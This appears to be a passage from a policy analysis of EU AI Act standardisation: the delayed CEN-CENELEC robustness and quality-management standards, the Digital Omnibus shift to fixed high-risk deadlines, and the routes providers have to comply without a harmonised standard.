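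The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November 2026. According to the case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and she added a series of suggestions. She made this call public two days later.

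The complaint was about whose interests the standards serve, not their lateness, but the secrecy makes the lateness harder to explain. Minutes from the groups working on robustness would probably show whether they were delayed by unresolved scientific questions, a shortage of people or disagreement. Without the minutes, outsiders depend on what CEN, CENELEC and the Commission choose to report.

### Why quality management finished first

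The obvious comparison is EN 18286, the quality management standard, which the same committee drafted under the same request. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. It went to Enquiry on 30 October 2025, seven weeks later than planned, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) on 30 July 2026, fifteen months after the original deadline for the whole set of standards.

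The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, and it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers who follow it now have a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 17 that it covers, but it does not help them much with Article 15. For example, the maker of a border face-recognition system can use EN 18286 to organise its testing, but still has to decide for itself how much accuracy the system may lose in bad light.

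CEN and CENELEC have not explained why this standard was finished first. Its subject probably helped, because companies have run quality management systems for decades. Auditors also don't need an agreed measure of robustness to check whether a procedure exists and whether staff follow it.

However, the drafters could not copy ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The European Commission had judged it unsuitable for Article 17 because its understanding of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. The committee therefore had to write its own draft here as well. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an overview by the law firm CMS, notes that this draft expressly redefines "quality" around regulatory compliance.

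The risk management standard complicates the comparison. The same working group drafted it, and it does not depend on robustness metrics either, yet it seems to have reached Enquiry about six months later, at roughly the same time as the cybersecurity standard. This may be because risk management raises a similar problem, since the drafters have to say how a provider should decide which risks to people's health and rights are acceptable. But the working group had three major standards to write, and may also have put the easiest one first.

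Starting Enquiry early mattered more than moving quickly afterwards. EN 18286 seems to have gone through a second vote, since the iTeh catalogue records that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026. If so, CEN and CENELEC finished their first standard without skipping the Formal Vote. The standard still came out six months before 31 January 2027, the date the catalogue had once given.

EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its Enquiry to taking effect. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would give providers a presumption of conformity in late April 2027. Skipping the Formal Vote could bring that date forward, and a critical assessment by the Commission could push it back. For robustness, the eleven and a half months cannot start until the committee has a draft to send out for Enquiry.

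## How the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline

On 19 November 2025, five weeks after the Technical Boards' decision, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that would give providers more time. It was part of a larger package meant to simplify EU digital law. The high-risk requirements were then due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems.

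### The proposed trigger

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), COM(2025) 836, would tie the start of the requirements to a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The requirements would apply to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to Annex I systems twelve months after it. If the Commission did not adopt the decision in time, the requirements would apply anyway from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

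If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 March 2027, the maker of a border face-recognition system (Annex III) would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, and the maker of a lift with an AI safety component (Annex I) from 1 March 2028. A decision on 1 September 2027 would have moved those dates to 1 March and 1 September 2028. Both are later than the final dates, so the final dates would have applied. A decision could therefore bring the start forward only if it came before 2 June 2027 for Annex III, or before 2 August 2027 for Annex I.

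The trigger also did not depend on standards alone. According to a recital, the supporting measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. The Commission could probably have started the countdown to the deadline with guidelines alone, without any standard on robustness.

If the full set of standards had been required, the trigger would almost certainly have had no effect on Annex III systems. The committee did not send the robustness draft to Enquiry by mid-June 2026, and at the pace of the quality management standard, EN 18286, a draft sent later would not have been ready for a decision before 2 June 2027.

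### Why Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates

Under the proposal, nobody could know when the requirements would start, and an Annex III provider might have had only six months' notice. A company that discovers in testing that its model fails in bad light may need longer than that to collect new images, retrain the model and test it again. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) advised clients to keep preparing for the original date because it was not clear that the Omnibus would pass. According to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex, although the Omnibus is meant to simplify them.

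Some governments shared this concern. In written comments the Council of the EU (2026) collected in February, Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions "essential" for legal certainty. The Council adopted a negotiating position with fixed dates on 13 March 2026. Parliament's Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees did the same on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason. Both institutions kept the Commission's two final dates and removed the trigger.

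This change did not disadvantage providers, because the requirements start on the final dates that the proposal had set as the latest possible. Parliament and Council gave up only the possibility of an earlier start, which would have benefited the people the requirements protect.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for Parliament's research service, reported that business groups still disagreed about when the requirements should start. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the two dates that the legislators chose. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the start to depend on the availability of standards and official guidance. The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the requirements to begin a year after the standards were in place. Linking the start to standards would have given providers more time than fixed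 dates only if the legislators had also removed the final dates, which neither Parliament nor the Council proposed.

### The law as adopted

The full Parliament approved its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, after nine hours of talks in their third meeting (Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*). The dates probably took up little of that time, since both sides had already proposed the same ones.

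Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban* reports a vote in Parliament of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support was much weaker than in March, but the vote is a poor measure of opinion on the postponement because the same text also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements.

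The European Parliament and Council of the EU signed the final act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk requirements would have begun to apply.

| Systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (listed uses) | 2 August 2026 | six months after a Commission decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
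| Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | twelve months after a Commission decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed tying the start of the obligations to the availability of support, but the legislators dropped that link and set calendar dates in the adopted law. Article 15 will apply to new Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, even if there is still no robustness standard by then.

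A few traces of the link between the standards and the deadline remain. Recital 40 gives the late standards as one reason for the new dates and says the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are in place "in due time". But recitals create no obligations of their own, and the law sets no consequence if the measures are late. A new paragraph in Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and the Annex I product laws together. These are meant to build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited, so they will come later still, and they may give the same experts more work.

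Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the high-risk requirements, including those on robustness and cybersecurity. If one standard is missing, a toy maker could therefore need an outside assessment, and its deadline would stay the same.

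### The arguments over postponement

Supporters argued mainly that compliance costs more without standards, because a provider working alone might have to redo its work once a standard appeared. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to Niestadt. Such a wide range suggests that the cost was not well known. Opponents could answer that harmonised standards are voluntary and that providers have known the legal requirements since 2024. In the Commission's own consultation, small and medium-sized companies asked for support tools, guidance and simplified compliance rather than changes to the law.

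That answer is weaker because the tools did not exist. By the original deadline of 2 August 2026, the Commission had not cited any standard written for the AI Act, so no provider could have had a presumption of conformity. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE considered the extension reasonable.

Member states had also been slow to designate the authorities that would supervise the rules and the bodies that would assess some of the systems, so legislators would have had some reason to postpone the deadline even if CEN and CENELEC had delivered every standard on time. A provider that needs an outside assessment can't get one until a member state designates a body to do it, though critics could fairly object that governments were giving themselves more time for a task they had neglected.

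Civil society groups objected that people would go without protection for longer. The consumer organisation BEUC criticised the delay, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the Omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics thought Europe was caving in to Big Tech. The European Commission had argued in its proposal that the effect on fundamental rights would stay the same, because the amendments did not change the substantive requirements for high-risk systems.

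The Commission's reply does not address systems already on the market. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system first sold before the start date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold in time, further units of the same type and model are covered too. A company that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if unchanged.

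The original Act already contained this exemption, but delaying the start date by sixteen months extends it to every Annex III design first sold during those months. How much this matters depends on how often providers change their systems and whether authorities treat retraining a model as a significant change in design.

Critics also complained that the Commission had not done an impact assessment. The Commission said the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Less than four months later, the Council chose a different option for the start date. But the Commission had less than nine months between its proposal and the original deadline, and a full assessment could easily have used up the six days left at the end.

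### Complying without a standard

A provider of an Annex III system may well have the cybersecurity standard by December 2027, but probably not the robustness standard. If the robustness draft moves at the same pace as EN 18286, it would have to reach Enquiry by the middle of this month to take effect in time. The amended Act leaves four ways to comply without a standard, and three of them are of limited use.

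A provider can choose its own measures and tests and justify them in the technical documentation, which under Article 11 must show that the system meets the requirements. The Omnibus allows small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", to use a simplified form for this documentation. The provider could borrow from the European drafts, the ISO methods or the Spanish guide. None of these gives a presumption of conformity, so an authority can question both the choice of tests and the thresholds.

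Providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, with or without a standard. But under Article 43(1), which the Omnibus did not amend, providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Without a robustness standard, the maker of a face-recognition system would need an outside assessment, and the assessor would have no agreed standard to use either.

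The Omnibus also leaves Article 41 unchanged, so the Commission may still write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies miss their deadline and it expects no harmonised standard to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. Common specifications would give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power. Its officials would also have to settle the questions about tests and thresholds that have occupied the committee, and providers can't require the Commission to begin that work.

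Under Article 42(2), a certificate from a European cybersecurity scheme can give a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, if the Commission has cited the scheme in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements the certificate covers. A certificate for conventional IT security would not show that a model can withstand poisoned training data, and no cybersecurity certificate would give a presumption of conformity with the robustness requirements.

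**The Cyber Resilience Act.** The Omnibus added Article 42(3) to the AI Act for AI systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on digital products. Systems that meet the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the legislators repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. But recital 19 limits the benefit to requirements that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers. The maker of a smart camera would still have to show that it had dealt with adversarial examples. The rule also would not help it meet robustness requirements, such as coping with a dirty lens.

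Some Annex I manufacturers may not have to meet Articles 9 to 15 in full, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already give equivalent protection. Machinery makers will follow requirements that the Commission must write into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has separate AI standards, AI Act standards can also give a presumption of conformity under that regulation, so a late robustness standard affects these manufacturers too. The only way for the provider of a new Annex III system to comply on robustness without waiting for CEN, CENELEC or the Commission is to develop and document its own solution.
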